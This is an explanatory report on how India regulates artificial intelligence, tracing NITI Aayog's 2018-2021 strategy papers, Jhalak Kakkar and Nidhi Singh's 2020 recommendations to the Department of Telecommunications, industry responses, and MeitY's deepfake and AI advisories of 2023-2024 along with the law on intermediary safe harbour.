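# Jhalak Kakkar on how India regulates artificial intelligence

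## Kakkar's role and the first government papers on AI, 2018 to 2021

Jhalak Kakkar is an Indian legal researcher who directs the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a technology law and policy research centre at National Law University Delhi. Since at least 2020 she has advised the Indian government on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). India has no Act of Parliament devoted to AI. The government has relied instead on policy papers, voluntary guidelines, notices to companies and older laws on data and the internet. Kakkar's work mostly comments on that choice.

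Kakkar worked on legislation before she turned to AI. According to *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, her staff biography at the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), she spent six years at PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi organisation that gives national and state legislators non-partisan analysis of bills and budgets. She tracked legislation in fields including science and technology, and later ran the organisation's work with members of Parliament. She took a master's degree at Harvard Law School and was a visiting researcher there on the governance of AI. At CCG she managed the technology and society team, and she is now Executive Director. She has also sat on the expert plenary and the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings governments and outside experts together on AI policy.

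### Who makes AI policy, and with what force

The main AI policy papers of 2018 to 2021 came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The Cabinet created it by resolution on 1 January 2015, and NITI Aayog's *Objectives and Features* lists its tasks as long-term strategy, policy inputs and technical advice to the central and state governments. It cannot make binding rules or fine anybody. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has more power because it administers the Information Technology Act, 2000, India's main internet law, and writes the rules under it.

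For a time, NITI Aayog and MeitY competed for control of India's AI programme. Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (2019) described a new committee, under the government's principal scientific adviser, that was to decide who would run it. Press reports put NITI Aayog's funding request at 70 to 75 billion rupees. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, blamed the dispute for delays to a planned national AI centre. MeitY was eventually chosen to carry out the programme, with NITI Aayog helping with planning, according to an Economic Times story that appeared in Communications Today as *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. So NITI Aayog was drafting India's AI principles, but MeitY was the body that could have turned them into rules.

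Sectoral regulators, which each supervise one industry, can also use the powers Parliament has given them over firms in that industry to regulate AI, without waiting for a law about AI. The Reserve Bank of India, for instance, oversees banking, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) oversees the securities markets.

These documents differ in legal force. An Act is a law that Parliament has passed, and courts enforce it against everyone it covers. Rules are more detailed law that the government writes under a power in an Act. They are also binding, but a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the Act. An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. Any duty it repeats from an Act or rules is already binding, but the force of anything it adds is open to dispute, as MeitY found when it issued an advisory on AI in March 2024. A NITI Aayog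 paper carries less weight than any of these because NITI Aayog doesn't supervise companies or administer any law it could use against them.

### The national strategy of June 2018

The finance minister called for a national AI programme in the 2018–19 budget speech. NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018. Most of the paper is about growth. NITI Aayog chose five areas where it expected AI to do the most social good: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It proposed research centres, retraining schemes and a national marketplace for data and AI models. It also hoped India would become a "garage" for emerging economies, developing AI products that other countries could use.

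NITI Aayog's paper covers regulation in one chapter near the end. NITI Aayog recommended a data protection law, sector guidelines that government and industry would write together, and self-regulation by developers. It also proposed ethics councils at the new research centres to define standard practice and monitor whether the centres followed it.

The most specific passage deals with who should pay when AI software causes damage, and here NITI Aayog floated four ideas:

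- Courts would apply a negligence test, under which a company pays only if it was careless. NITI Aayog preferred this to strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was.
- A "safe harbour" would limit the liability of a company that had taken proper steps to design, test, monitor and improve its product.
- Where several companies had a hand in the harm, each would pay only its own share. None would be liable for the whole sum.
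- Nobody could sue over a merely speculative or feared injury.

All four favour the developer. An injured person would have to prove carelessness, although NITI Aayog wrote in the same chapter that even experts often cannot explain how AI systems work internally. NITI Aayog's reasoning was that the debate should move from blame to finding the component that failed, as the airline industry does after crashes. But airlines work under compulsory investigation and licensing, and NITI Aayog proposed nothing comparable for AI.

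The strategy was not binding. NITI Aayog called its recommendations "descriptive rather than prescriptive by design" and deliberately left out details of execution and cost. It did not settle what the sector guidelines would contain or who would enforce them. Even if the government had adopted the whole strategy, the ethics councils would have covered the research centres but not the companies and ministries using AI.

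In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, an early response from the Centre for Internet and Society, a Bangalore research organisation, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed the strategy as a step forward but objected to its reliance on industry self-regulation, because India lacked robust industry bodies. They found nothing on redress for people harmed by AI, no recognition that some uses are more dangerous than others, and no invitation for public comment. They also objected to the idea of India as a test-bed while it had no comprehensive privacy law. The objection to self-regulation is a little harsh, since NITI Aayog also asked for a data protection law, but until that law existed, India would have to rely mostly on self-regulation.

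### Two drafts for comment in 2020

NITI Aayog returned to the subject with its *Working Document* (2020), subtitled "Towards Responsible #AIforAll", a set of slides for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020. NITI Aayog invited comments until 20 August and included a disclaimer that the contents did not necessarily reflect its own views. CCG was among the organisations that replied, and Kakkar and her colleague there, Nidhi Singh, later drew on that reply in further advice to policymakers.

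The July draft proposed seven principles for responsible AI and surveyed Indian law. NITI Aayog concluded that legal protection "largely exists, but needs to adapt". Consumer law, for example, already assigned responsibility for faulty products and services, but nobody had worked out how to divide responsibility for an AI system's decision among the people who built, trained and deployed it. The draft's entry for India under guidelines or regulations specifically for AI read "Not yet defined". NITI Aayog suggested that a research institution should maintain and update the principles. The draft would not have been binding, and it left enforcement for a later paper.

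That paper appeared on 18 November 2020, again as slides. The first deadline for comments was 15 December. SFLC.in, a Delhi digital rights group, criticised this in *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* as shorter than the thirty days government policy requires. The version now on NITI Aayog's website gives the deadline as 15 January 2021.

NITI Aayog's draft *Working Document* on enforcement treated government and business quite differently. A public body that wanted to buy an AI system might have to set up an ethics committee with a data scientist, a lawyer, a sector specialist, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the affected community. The committee would weigh likely harms against benefits and recommend whether to approve the system. It would also decide how much review the system needed, including any outside audit, and make sure people could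 afford to complain about its decisions. Whistleblowers would have protection.

NITI Aayog thought voluntary self-regulation "may be a good starting point" for private companies. For high-risk uses, which it defined as those that could cause significant harm to individuals, the government might make compliance mandatory. A company would then either declare its own compliance or submit to an independent audit, depending on the risk. This partly answered the complaint by Abraham and colleagues that the strategy had treated all uses alike. But NITI Aayog had no method for deciding which uses were high-risk, and asked the public to suggest one.

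A new Council for Ethics and Technology would sit above all this. Although it was labelled an "oversight body", NITI Aayog gave it an advisory role, reasoning that existing regulators were best placed to enforce standards. The slides attribute the idea of such a body to the 2018 strategy, but the strategy's list of actions for government contains only the ethics councils and a centre for studying the social and commercial sustainability of technology. *Going beyond hashtags*, a summary of comments by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, raised concerns about the extent of the council's role and pointed to the need for robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses of AI.

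### The final papers of 2021

The finished version came in two parts. The first, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), dates from February and sets out the seven principles in full:

1. **Safety and reliability.** AI should work as intended, with safeguards and monitoring throughout its life. People who suffer unexpected harm should have access to redress and compensation.
2. **Equality.** A system should treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.
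3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** A system should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of religion, caste, sex or another marker of identity, or unfairly shut people out of services and benefits.
4. **Privacy and security.** Developers should protect the data they use for training and give access only to authorised people.
5. **Transparency.** Developers should record how a system works and, as far as possible, open it to outside scrutiny and audit.
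6. **Accountability.** Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their own actions, and should assess its effects, arrange audits and provide a way to complain.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values.** AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony.

NITI Aayog derived the principles from the Constitution, chiefly from the rights to equality, non-discrimination, life and privacy. It relied on "constitutional morality", the Supreme Court's idea that the values of the Constitution prevail over majority opinion when the two conflict. The court used this idea in *Navtej Johar*, its 2018 judgment decriminalising gay sex. The seventh principle fits badly with it, because a system that treats an unpopular minority fairly may well disturb what the majority regards as social harmony. NITI Aayog did not explain whether fairness or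 harmony should then give way.

NITI Aayog based the principles on a division of AI's risks into "systems" and "societal" considerations. Systems considerations are the direct effects of an AI system on the people subject to its decisions, and they usually arise from how it was built or deployed. NITI Aayog counted seven: whether the system is understood well enough to deploy safely, whether its decisions can be explained afterwards, bias against particular groups, wrongful exclusion from services, accountability, privacy and security. A cancer-screening tool that mishandles patients' records, for example, raises a systems consideration. Societal considerations are the wider effects of using AI at all, including on people who have no contact with the system. NITI Aayog discussed two, job losses and malicious uses such as psychological profiling. It illustrated profiling with the Cambridge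 Analytica scandal, in which about 270,000 Facebook users installed an app that leaked the data of up to 87 million people, more than 560,000 of them in India.

The division matters because it affects who has to act. A developer can test for bias or restrict access to data, but no single developer can do much about unemployment. NITI Aayog accepted that societal risks may need government policy. It limited its analysis to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set aside the possibility of more general ones.

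NITI Aayog also argued against a general AI law in the February paper. It said that regulation has historically lagged behind technology, that the risks of AI were still too poorly understood for lasting rules, and that they varied too much between uses for a single set of requirements. It favoured common principles, with stricter treatment for riskier uses, and offered organisations a self-assessment guide in the meantime. It again left enforcement to the next paper.

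The second part of *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), published in August, dealt with enforcement. It proposed stricter requirements for uses of AI with greater potential for harm. Low-risk uses could rely on self-regulation. Where the risk was unclear, companies could try systems out in a "sandbox", a supervised trial with lighter rules. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider making responsible practices compulsory. The paper recommended the same for AI that the government buys. Existing sectoral regulators would stay in charge "for the time being", partly to spare companies conflicting instructions, and new legislation might follow as high-risk uses matured.

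The proposed mandate for government suppliers would be easier to carry out than the one for private companies, because the government can write conditions into its contracts without a new Act. To bind private companies that sell to each other or to the public, it needs an Act, rules under an Act, or a regulator with suitable powers, and some fields have no such regulator. NITI Aayog's slides of July 2020 illustrated bias with Amazon's résumé-screening system, which discriminated against women. Recruitment in India has no regulator like the one for banking, so it is hard to see who would have told a company to stop using such a tool under the August scheme.

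The Council for Ethics and Technology would not have filled the gap, because it could not investigate or punish anyone. Satish and Syal described an independent body of experts from computer science, law, social science, industry, civil society and several other fields, with a remit over the whole digital sector. It would help regulators and ministries draft policy and legislation, write model guidelines, identify high-risk uses and keep the states' policies consistent. They were anxious to keep it from becoming another layer of supervision that hampered innovation. Their models, the British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Singapore's advisory council on AI, were also advisory. There seems to be no public record that the Indian government ever set up the Council.

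### What had legal force at the end of 2021

None of the five NITI Aayog papers made law. With one small exception, AI was governed by laws that Parliament, ministries and regulators had made for other purposes. The exception was a set of circulars that SEBI issued in January and May 2019, which required stockbrokers, exchanges, mutual funds and other market bodies to report the AI and machine-learning systems they used. NITI Aayog explained that the purpose was to build an inventory that could guide later policy. The circulars did not set standards of fairness or accuracy for these systems.

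Data protection depended on the Information Technology Act and 2011 rules on sensitive personal information. These covered companies whatever technology they used, but not government agencies. Consumer protection law, the rules on medical devices and the right to information applied to AI where the facts fit. Judges already had to give reasons for their decisions, so Satish and Syal inferred that any AI taking over judicial work would probably have to be explainable. Some states had gone further on paper. Tamil Nadu, for example, had a 2020 policy for scoring AI systems before their public release.

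The Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 would have changed more than any other measure. NITI Aayog called it the closest thing India had to an overarching law on AI. The bill would have created a data protection authority that could issue codes of practice, including on privacy in AI. Parliament had still not passed it at the end of 2021.

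## What Kakkar recommended in 2020: constitutional rights and common principles

Kakkar made her fullest argument about AI regulation in advice that she and Nidhi Singh wrote to the Department of Telecommunications (DoT). According to NASSCOM (2020), the trade association of India's technology industry, a DoT committee on AI standards had published a proposal for an "Indian AI Stack" on 2 September 2020. A stack is a set of technical layers that work together. NASSCOM's *Request for Inputs* lists five horizontal layers, for infrastructure, storage, computing, applications and data exchange, and one vertical layer for security and governance. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the committee wanted to remove obstacles to using AI and make it uniform across sectors.

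The governance layer was meant to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy across the whole stack. In *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, Kakkar and Singh replied that nobody could design such a layer without first deciding how India should regulate AI, and they spent most of their seventy-odd pages on that question. They wrote less about the engineering, but they questioned one of the committee's main ideas, saying they could not see how central control of data would reduce bias.

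The submission is undated but cites a blog post of 23 September 2020. It draws heavily on the comments that CCG had sent NITI Aayog that month about the July draft. Kakkar and Singh cite those comments under the Centre's name alone, and it is not clear who wrote them, so only the DoT submission can safely be treated as Kakkar's work.

### From the Constitution to common principles

Kakkar and Singh began with the Constitution. The DoT committee had discussed bias and privacy, but not what the constitutional rights to equality and privacy would require of an AI system. In their view, any rules for AI must meet the standards the Supreme Court has set for those rights and for freedom of speech, assembly and association.

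On equality, Kakkar and Singh relied on Article 14, which guarantees everyone equality before the law, and Article 15, which forbids the state to discriminate by religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. An AI system that learns from past decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. The 2018 national strategy had proposed finding the bias in a dataset and reducing it. They called this a useful start but said it missed that datasets are biased "because they arise from a biased, unequal and discriminatory world". In one of their examples, an employer in a city centre trains a system to recognise good employees and counts punctuality as a sign of one. People from poorer suburbs, who travel further, are late more often, so the system learns to mark down their neighbourhoods. Cleaner data may not be enough to prevent this, because the result would be unfair even if every record of lateness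 were accurate.

Kakkar and Singh applied the privacy test from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy. Under that test, a government intrusion must be permitted by law, have a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim. Justice Kaul, one of the judges, added a requirement for safeguards against abuse. The government was then seeking bids for a national facial recognition system. Kakkar and Singh wanted public consultation before any such system was used in public places, and thought the government should use one, "if at all", only in specific contexts and for a particular purpose.

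Kakkar and Singh say much less about speech, which they mention mostly as something surveillance may discourage. Their constitutional argument is also limited because Article 15, as they describe it, and the *Puttaswamy* test both restrain the state. Both are strong grounds for regulating a police force but weaker ones for regulating a private lender, and Kakkar and Singh wanted the rules to cover every product and service that uses AI.

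Kakkar and Singh wanted a higher threshold for government, with closer scrutiny of a system's design and use, especially where it directly affects fundamental rights. They took the idea from risk-based regulation in Europe. The European Commission was considering rules that depended on the sector and the intended use, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of risk, from vending machines, which would need no regulation, to autonomous weapons. They argued that India should at the very least apply a higher threshold to policing, surveillance, sentencing and welfare, where a bad system can damage the rights of a broad cross-section of the population.

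Their evidence for this came from the United States. They cited criticism that COMPAS, a tool some courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against certain racial groups, and research by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on automated welfare decisions that hurt the poor. These cases show that public systems can do serious harm, but not that private ones do less, and another of their examples, Amazon's recruitment tool, was private. A better reason for treating government differently is that someone turned down by one bank can try another, but a family can get a ration card only from the government.

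Kakkar and Singh thought there was "tremendous value" in having sectoral regulators examine AI in their own fields, such as a banking regulator examining AI in banking, because they know those fields. But regulators working separately might produce conflicting rules, and they may lack the technical knowledge to inspect an AI system. Kakkar and Singh therefore proposed an overarching framework with one set of principles for every sector. Each regulator would write its own detailed rules under that framework and get technical help to do so.

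Existing laws would also have to change. The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988, for instance, assumes a human driver. Under consumer law, a person claiming compensation for a faulty product usually has to prove that it had a defect and that the defect caused the damage. Few customers could prove either about software that its own developers cannot fully explain. Kakkar and Singh asked for a detailed study of the problem and suggested that changing the burden of proof might be one answer. The 2018 strategy, by contrast, had favoured making injured people prove carelessness.

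Finally, they wanted India to check AI systems built in one setting before anyone used them in another. NITI Aayog hoped India would supply AI to 40 per cent of the world, and India would also import systems from the United States, Europe and China. Even within one country, a diagnostic tool trained on records from well-equipped city hospitals may do badly in a rural clinic, and the DoT committee had suggested using AI to improve rural access to health care.

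### A tool for each principle

The rest of the submission covers five principles: safety and reliability; equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy; transparency; and accountability. These are close to the seven in NITI Aayog's July draft, but Kakkar and Singh merged two and left out the one on positive human values without saying why. For each principle, they suggested at least one practical tool, usually borrowed from abroad.

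To keep AI systems safe, Kakkar and Singh recommended human oversight that increases with the risk. A person should review decisions about government benefits before they take effect, and should be able to intervene while a self-driving car is moving. For less sensitive systems, it may be enough to let users request a human review afterwards. Kakkar and Singh also suggested that in particularly sensitive sectors India might follow its rules on medical devices, which manufacturers and importers must register with a central authority before sale. Systems that keep learning after release would need to be re-examined periodically.

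For equality, Kakkar and Singh recommended a checklist based on one from Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. One question is whether the system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, or a proxy, meaning other data that reveals the characteristic. They say a "yes" would show indirect bias, which looks like a slip, since lawyers would normally call this direct discrimination. Another question is whether the algorithm or its training data puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If so, this is apparent indirect discrimination, and whoever uses the system has to show a legitimate aim that justifies it. The developer, an outside auditor or a regulator might fill in the checklist, depending on the risk.

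The privacy tool is modelled on aviation accident investigations. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, a country must investigate serious accidents involving foreign aircraft on its territory, to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Kakkar and Singh proposed similar investigations of AI incidents involving significant breaches of privacy or security, with countries sharing the reports. NITI Aayog's airline comparison in 2018 did not include such investigations. Kakkar and Singh did not say who in India would carry them out.

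They also recommended strengthening the 2019 data protection bill by adding a right, which European law provides, to object to decisions made solely by automated processing. They were uneasy about the bill's "sandbox" for AI because the new data protection authority could relax some protections for companies in it, including the limits on how long they keep personal data.

For transparency, Kakkar and Singh recommended model cards, which researchers at Google had proposed. A model card is a short document that comes with a trained AI model and reports how well it performed in tests under different conditions and for different groups of people. It also states what the model is for, so that buyers don't use it for something else. A card does not explain how a model reaches a particular decision, and Kakkar and Singh accepted that complete transparency may be impossible. They also wanted developers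 to document their data and training methods, and people to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

For accountability, Kakkar and Singh proposed checks before, during and after use. Before release, auditors would define the system's purpose and risks, identify the people involved, collect the records, test the system (including with hostile and extreme inputs) and plan how to reduce the risks they found. The developers would then monitor it in use. Afterwards, anyone it harmed could go to an AI ombudsperson, who would ensure that allegedly unfair systems were audited. They could also use a guided complaints process as simple as a request under India's right to information law. Kakkar and Singh took the ideas for the ombudsperson and the complaints process from a report by Atomium, a European policy institute.

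### An illustration: an imported welfare system

In a hypothetical case, an Indian state buys foreign software to decide which households receive subsidised grain. The supplier trained it on families with payslips and bank accounts.

1. Officials read the model card before they buy. It gives error rates for city wage earners but none for rural day labourers, so they insist on a test with local records.
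2. An auditor works through the bias checklist. The software does not use caste, but it does use the applicant's village, and in this district one caste makes up most of certain villages. The auditor treats village as a proxy, and the supplier removes it.
3. The state starts using the software, which marks 10,000 households as ineligible. An official has to review each case before the grain stops. At fifteen minutes a case, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.
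4. An official wrongly confirms one refusal. The family fills in a simple complaint form, and similar complaints from the same district lead the ombudsperson to have the system audited.
5. Applicants' files leak. Investigators find the cause and send their report to other governments that use the software.

Most of the case is realistic. Telangana had already started using AI and data analytics in its ration system, where Kakkar and Singh saw dangers of caste and class bias, poor people being classified as not poor, and exclusion because of bad internet connections. Human review is the most important of the five tools for the family, and the most expensive. An official with two minutes for each case will probably approve whatever the software suggests, and Kakkar and Singh did not say how much time or information a reviewer should have.

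The family's treatment during the review also matters. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) describes a good arrangement in the national health insurance scheme, where software flags possible fraud. Patients still receive their treatment without delay, while the payment to the hospital waits until officials have investigated. A grain scheme could likewise keep supplying a household until an official had confirmed that it was ineligible.

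The last two steps also have gaps. Kakkar and Singh did not give the ombudsperson a deadline or an explicit power to restore a benefit. They proposed investigations for breaches of privacy and security, which would cover the leak but might not cover thousands of wrongful refusals. Elsewhere in the submission they mention investigators who look into any "harmful outcome", which would be a better rule.

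### Would this need a new law?

Kakkar and Singh thought it might help to have "an overarching legislation or framework", but they did not insist on an AI Act. Their wording leaves open whether the common principles would be legally binding. Some of their tools need no new law, because a government department could require a model card, a completed checklist and human review in its own contracts. The department would still need a law permitting any use of AI that intrudes on privacy, as the first part of the *Puttaswamy* test requires, but that law need not be about AI.

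Other recommendations required legislation. Only Parliament can change the burden of proof in the Consumer Protection Act or add a right to a data protection bill. Kakkar and Singh recognised that regulators may need new powers to inspect AI systems. An ombudsperson would also need legal authority to make a private company hand over its records. The DoT committee could not make any of these changes because its job was to write technical standards.

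The submission divides enforcement among several bodies and does not propose a single AI regulator. Sectoral regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, "independent oversight bodies" would assess complaints, and the ombudsperson would deal with unfair systems. Relying on sectoral regulators makes sense for banking or medical devices, but Kakkar and Singh did not say who would take charge in a field without a regulator, such as recruitment.

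Kakkar and Singh's case against leaving AI to separate regulators has a related weakness. If the common principles are only guidance, two regulators can read them differently, or ignore them, and the rules will conflict just as before. Someone must be able to make the regulators follow the principles, and that probably takes a statute. The argument for common principles is therefore also a fairly strong argument for a statute, though Kakkar and Singh stopped short of demanding one.

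### What the software industry wanted

In January 2021 BSA, a software trade group whose members included Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, asked for a much lighter approach. BSA (2021) was a reply to NITI Aayog's draft on enforcement, not to Kakkar and Singh, but it covered much of the same ground. It asked NITI Aayog to remove references to "enforcement mechanisms" and make the whole framework advisory, arguing that prescriptive rules could be counterproductive in such a fast-changing field.

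Both submissions favoured risk-based regulation and cited the same European Commission white paper. Kakkar and Singh used it to argue for stricter treatment of government systems. BSA stressed the Commission's warning against rules so prescriptive that they would burden small firms. It also wanted NITI Aayog to restrict any guidelines on government purchasing to a narrow set of high-risk uses. The two sides may not have disagreed much about the hardest cases, since a system that can cut off a family's food is high-risk by almost any definition.

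They disagreed more sharply about imported systems. BSA opposed national or local standards because differing standards would raise costs and make it harder for Indian companies to sell abroad. Kakkar and Singh wanted India to develop its own standards and processes for checking imported systems. BSA's point about cost is fair, and India could address much of it by using international testing methods. But an international standard can only specify how to measure a system's error rate, so someone would still have to test the system on ration-card holders in Telangana to find its error rate among them.

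The Internet Freedom Foundation, responding to the same draft, took a position closer to Kakkar and Singh's. It asked for concrete overarching principles and robust regulation of the private sector.

### Comparison with NITI Aayog's 2021 papers

Like the submission, NITI Aayog's final papers start from constitutional rights and call for closer scrutiny of systems that could violate them. In February 2021 NITI Aayog also said India needed an overarching guidance framework and asked for complaints procedures that everyone could afford and use. It noted that people usually step in where an AI decision has serious consequences. Its appendices on self-assessment and model transparency deal with the same subjects as the checklist and the model cards. In August NITI Aayog said any assessment of harm should cover the people around a system as well as the software.

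None of this proves that CCG influenced the papers. NITI Aayog had put its seven principles in the July 2020 draft before CCG commented. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* credited the draft with recognising that responsible AI must meet constitutional responsibilities, so the constitutional approach did not begin with CCG's reply. Risk-based regulation was already under discussion in Europe. The acknowledgements in the two 2021 papers list the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, Google and several academics, but not CCG. NITI Aayog said it had used feedback from public consultations, so CCG's comments may have had some influence, but there is no record of what it took from them.

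The same caution applies to BSA. In the August paper's title, "Operationalizing Principles" replaced the draft's "Enforcement Mechanisms", much as BSA would have liked. But NITI Aayog also recommended compulsory responsible-AI practices for all government purchases of AI and standards based mainly on Indian conditions, both of which BSA had argued against.

NITI Aayog left several of Kakkar and Singh's more demanding proposals out of the sections where one would expect them. In its February chapter on the law, it described the 2019 data protection bill at some length but did not mention the lack of a right to object to automated decisions or suggest changing the burden of proof. There it also recounted the American investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, but did not propose similar investigations for India. In its August discussion of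 regulation, it mentioned the need for ways to complain, but not an ombudsperson. Apart from the investigations, these proposals would have made it easier for people to challenge an AI system's decision or win compensation for harm it caused.

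## MeitY's changes of position, 2023 to March 2024

NITI Aayog could only recommend its AI principles, but MeitY could write binding rules under the Information Technology Act (IT Act). From March 2023 to March 2024, the government proposed to regulate high-risk AI, told Parliament that it planned no AI law, demanded that companies get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, and dropped that demand two weeks later.

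Kakkar seems not to have commented publicly on these decisions. In the same period, though, she and two co-authors wrote about safe harbour, the legal protection that MeitY threatened to take away from companies that disobeyed.

### Mixed signals in 2023

In March 2023 MeitY presented its outline of a Digital India Act, which was to replace the IT Act. The outline referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India. In April the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or "regulating the growth of AI in the country". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can restrict a few dangerous uses without trying to slow an industry down. But a company that read both could not have known whether to expect binding rules.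 Mohanty and Sahu, who conducted seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, attribute the inconsistency to disagreement inside the government between MeitY, which favoured light regulation, and other officials, who wanted more control.

The blueprint also put safe harbour in doubt. *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (Parul, 2023) reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, said the protection had made sense when platforms had no control over what their users posted. *Safe Harbour Protection* (Dhawan, 2023), an article hosted on CCG's website, defended safe harbour against the government's claim that platforms now curate what people see.

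Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, then became the most urgent subject. On 5 November 2023 the fact-checking site Alt News reported that a popular video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna was a deepfake, and Chandrasekhar pointed to the existing rules under the IT Act. Two CCG researchers replied in the Indian Express with *Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake* (Giridhar and Singh, 2023). Nidhi Singh had been Kakkar's co-author in 2020, but Kakkar was not an author of this piece. Giridhar and Singh opposed a blanket ban because the same technology can disguise journalists working under oppressive governments. They thought watermarks on AI-generated videos would be a good first step towards detection. They warned against "reactionary calls" for special rules on the spread of deepfakes, and hoped the Digital India Act would deal with AI and online platforms together.

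### How safe harbour works

An intermediary, in Indian law, is a service that stores or transmits material for other people, such as a social media platform. Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries from civil and criminal liability for what their users post. Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, set out four conditions for this protection:

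- The intermediary only provides access to a communication system, or else does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents.
- It complies with the government's 2021 rules for intermediaries.
- It removes unlawful material after a court order or a government notice.
- It does not help anyone commit an unlawful act on its network.

The second condition gives MeitY its leverage over platforms. MeitY writes the rules, so it can add duties without a new Act of Parliament, and a platform that neglects a duty risks losing its safe harbour.

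Suppose a user posts an AI-written article that falsely accuses a doctor of selling fake medicine. A complaint from the doctor would not normally end the platform's safe harbour, because the Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) that a platform has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material only when it receives a court order to that effect. If the platform has lost safe harbour for some other reason, the doctor can sue it or seek a prosecution, since defamation is also a crime in India. The doctor still has to prove that the article was unlawful, that the platform shares liability for it, and that safe harbour does not apply.

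In *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), MeitY's written answer to Parliament on 2 February, Chandrasekhar said that an intermediary that failed to follow the rules would "automatically" lose its exemption. Kakkar and colleagues explain, however, that the loss has no effect without a court case, and they knew of no platform that a court had finally held liable for its users' posts. They still thought the exemption vital, because Indian law makes so many kinds of speech a crime that a platform without it would face constant legal risk.

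MeitY had other ways to put pressure on companies. Under section 69A of the IT Act, the government can order an intermediary to block material on grounds such as national security and public order, and refusal is punishable by up to seven years in prison. Large foreign platforms must also keep officers in India, who may be personally liable. A company with staff in Delhi might therefore follow a legally doubtful advisory without waiting for a court to rule on it.

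The threat of losing safe harbour applies less well to AI developers, because safe harbour covers other people's material and a chatbot composes its own answers. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin", and they reported that a generative AI system may be neither an intermediary nor a publisher. If a developer never had safe harbour, the threat has no force, although the developer may be directly liable for what its chatbot writes.

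### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

MeitY used this leverage against deepfakes in an advisory of 26 December 2023, one of several it had sent to intermediaries. That date comes from MeitY's own documents, but *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, gives 23 December, probably by mistake.

According to MeitY's answer to Parliament, intermediaries had to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and give users a simple way to report them. They had to tell users, at registration and at every login, what the rules prohibited. They also had to obey the government's Grievance Appellate Committees, which hear users' appeals, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. MeitY warned that intermediaries would lose safe harbour if they did not comply.

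Much of this repeated the 2021 rules, but some of it went further. According to Kakkar and colleagues, the rules require platforms to remind users once a year that they can lose material or accounts for breaking the terms of service. MeitY was now asking for a warning at every login, a much heavier duty. Kakkar and colleagues also explain that platforms generally have to remove material only after a court or government order, with exceptions such as intimate images. MeitY was now asking platforms to look for misinformation themselves.

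### The two advisories of March 2024

On Friday, 1 March 2024, MeitY issued a far more ambitious advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*. JSA connected it with a recent row over Google's Gemini AI. Under the advisory's most controversial clause, anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users in India needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". MeitY did not define "unreliable", explain how to apply, or set itself a deadline for answering. It wanted immediate compliance and a report from every intermediary within 15 days.

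The ministers soon narrowed the advisory in public. Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that it was for "significant and large platforms" and not for start-ups. On 4 March Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said it was not binding and applied only to significant social media intermediaries, meaning platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Read literally, Vaishnaw's version would have exempted even a very large AI developer that did not run a social network.

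MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, again on a Friday evening, the day before the reports were due. The table compares the two texts. It relies on two law firms' accounts for the second, AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
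| Government permission | Companies need it before offering under-tested or unreliable AI to users in India | Companies no longer need it |
| Labels on unreliable models | Companies must warn that the output may be wrong | Same |
| Consent notices | Companies may use a "consent popup" to give the warning | Companies may use a pop-up or an equivalent |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections | Same |
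| Unlawful content | Companies must not let people use AI to share content that breaks the 2021 rules or the IT Act | Now includes content that breaks any other law |
| Synthetic content that could mislead | Companies should add a label or permanent metadata that shows its origin | Same, but it should also identify whoever alters the content |
| Report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Companies no longer have to send one |

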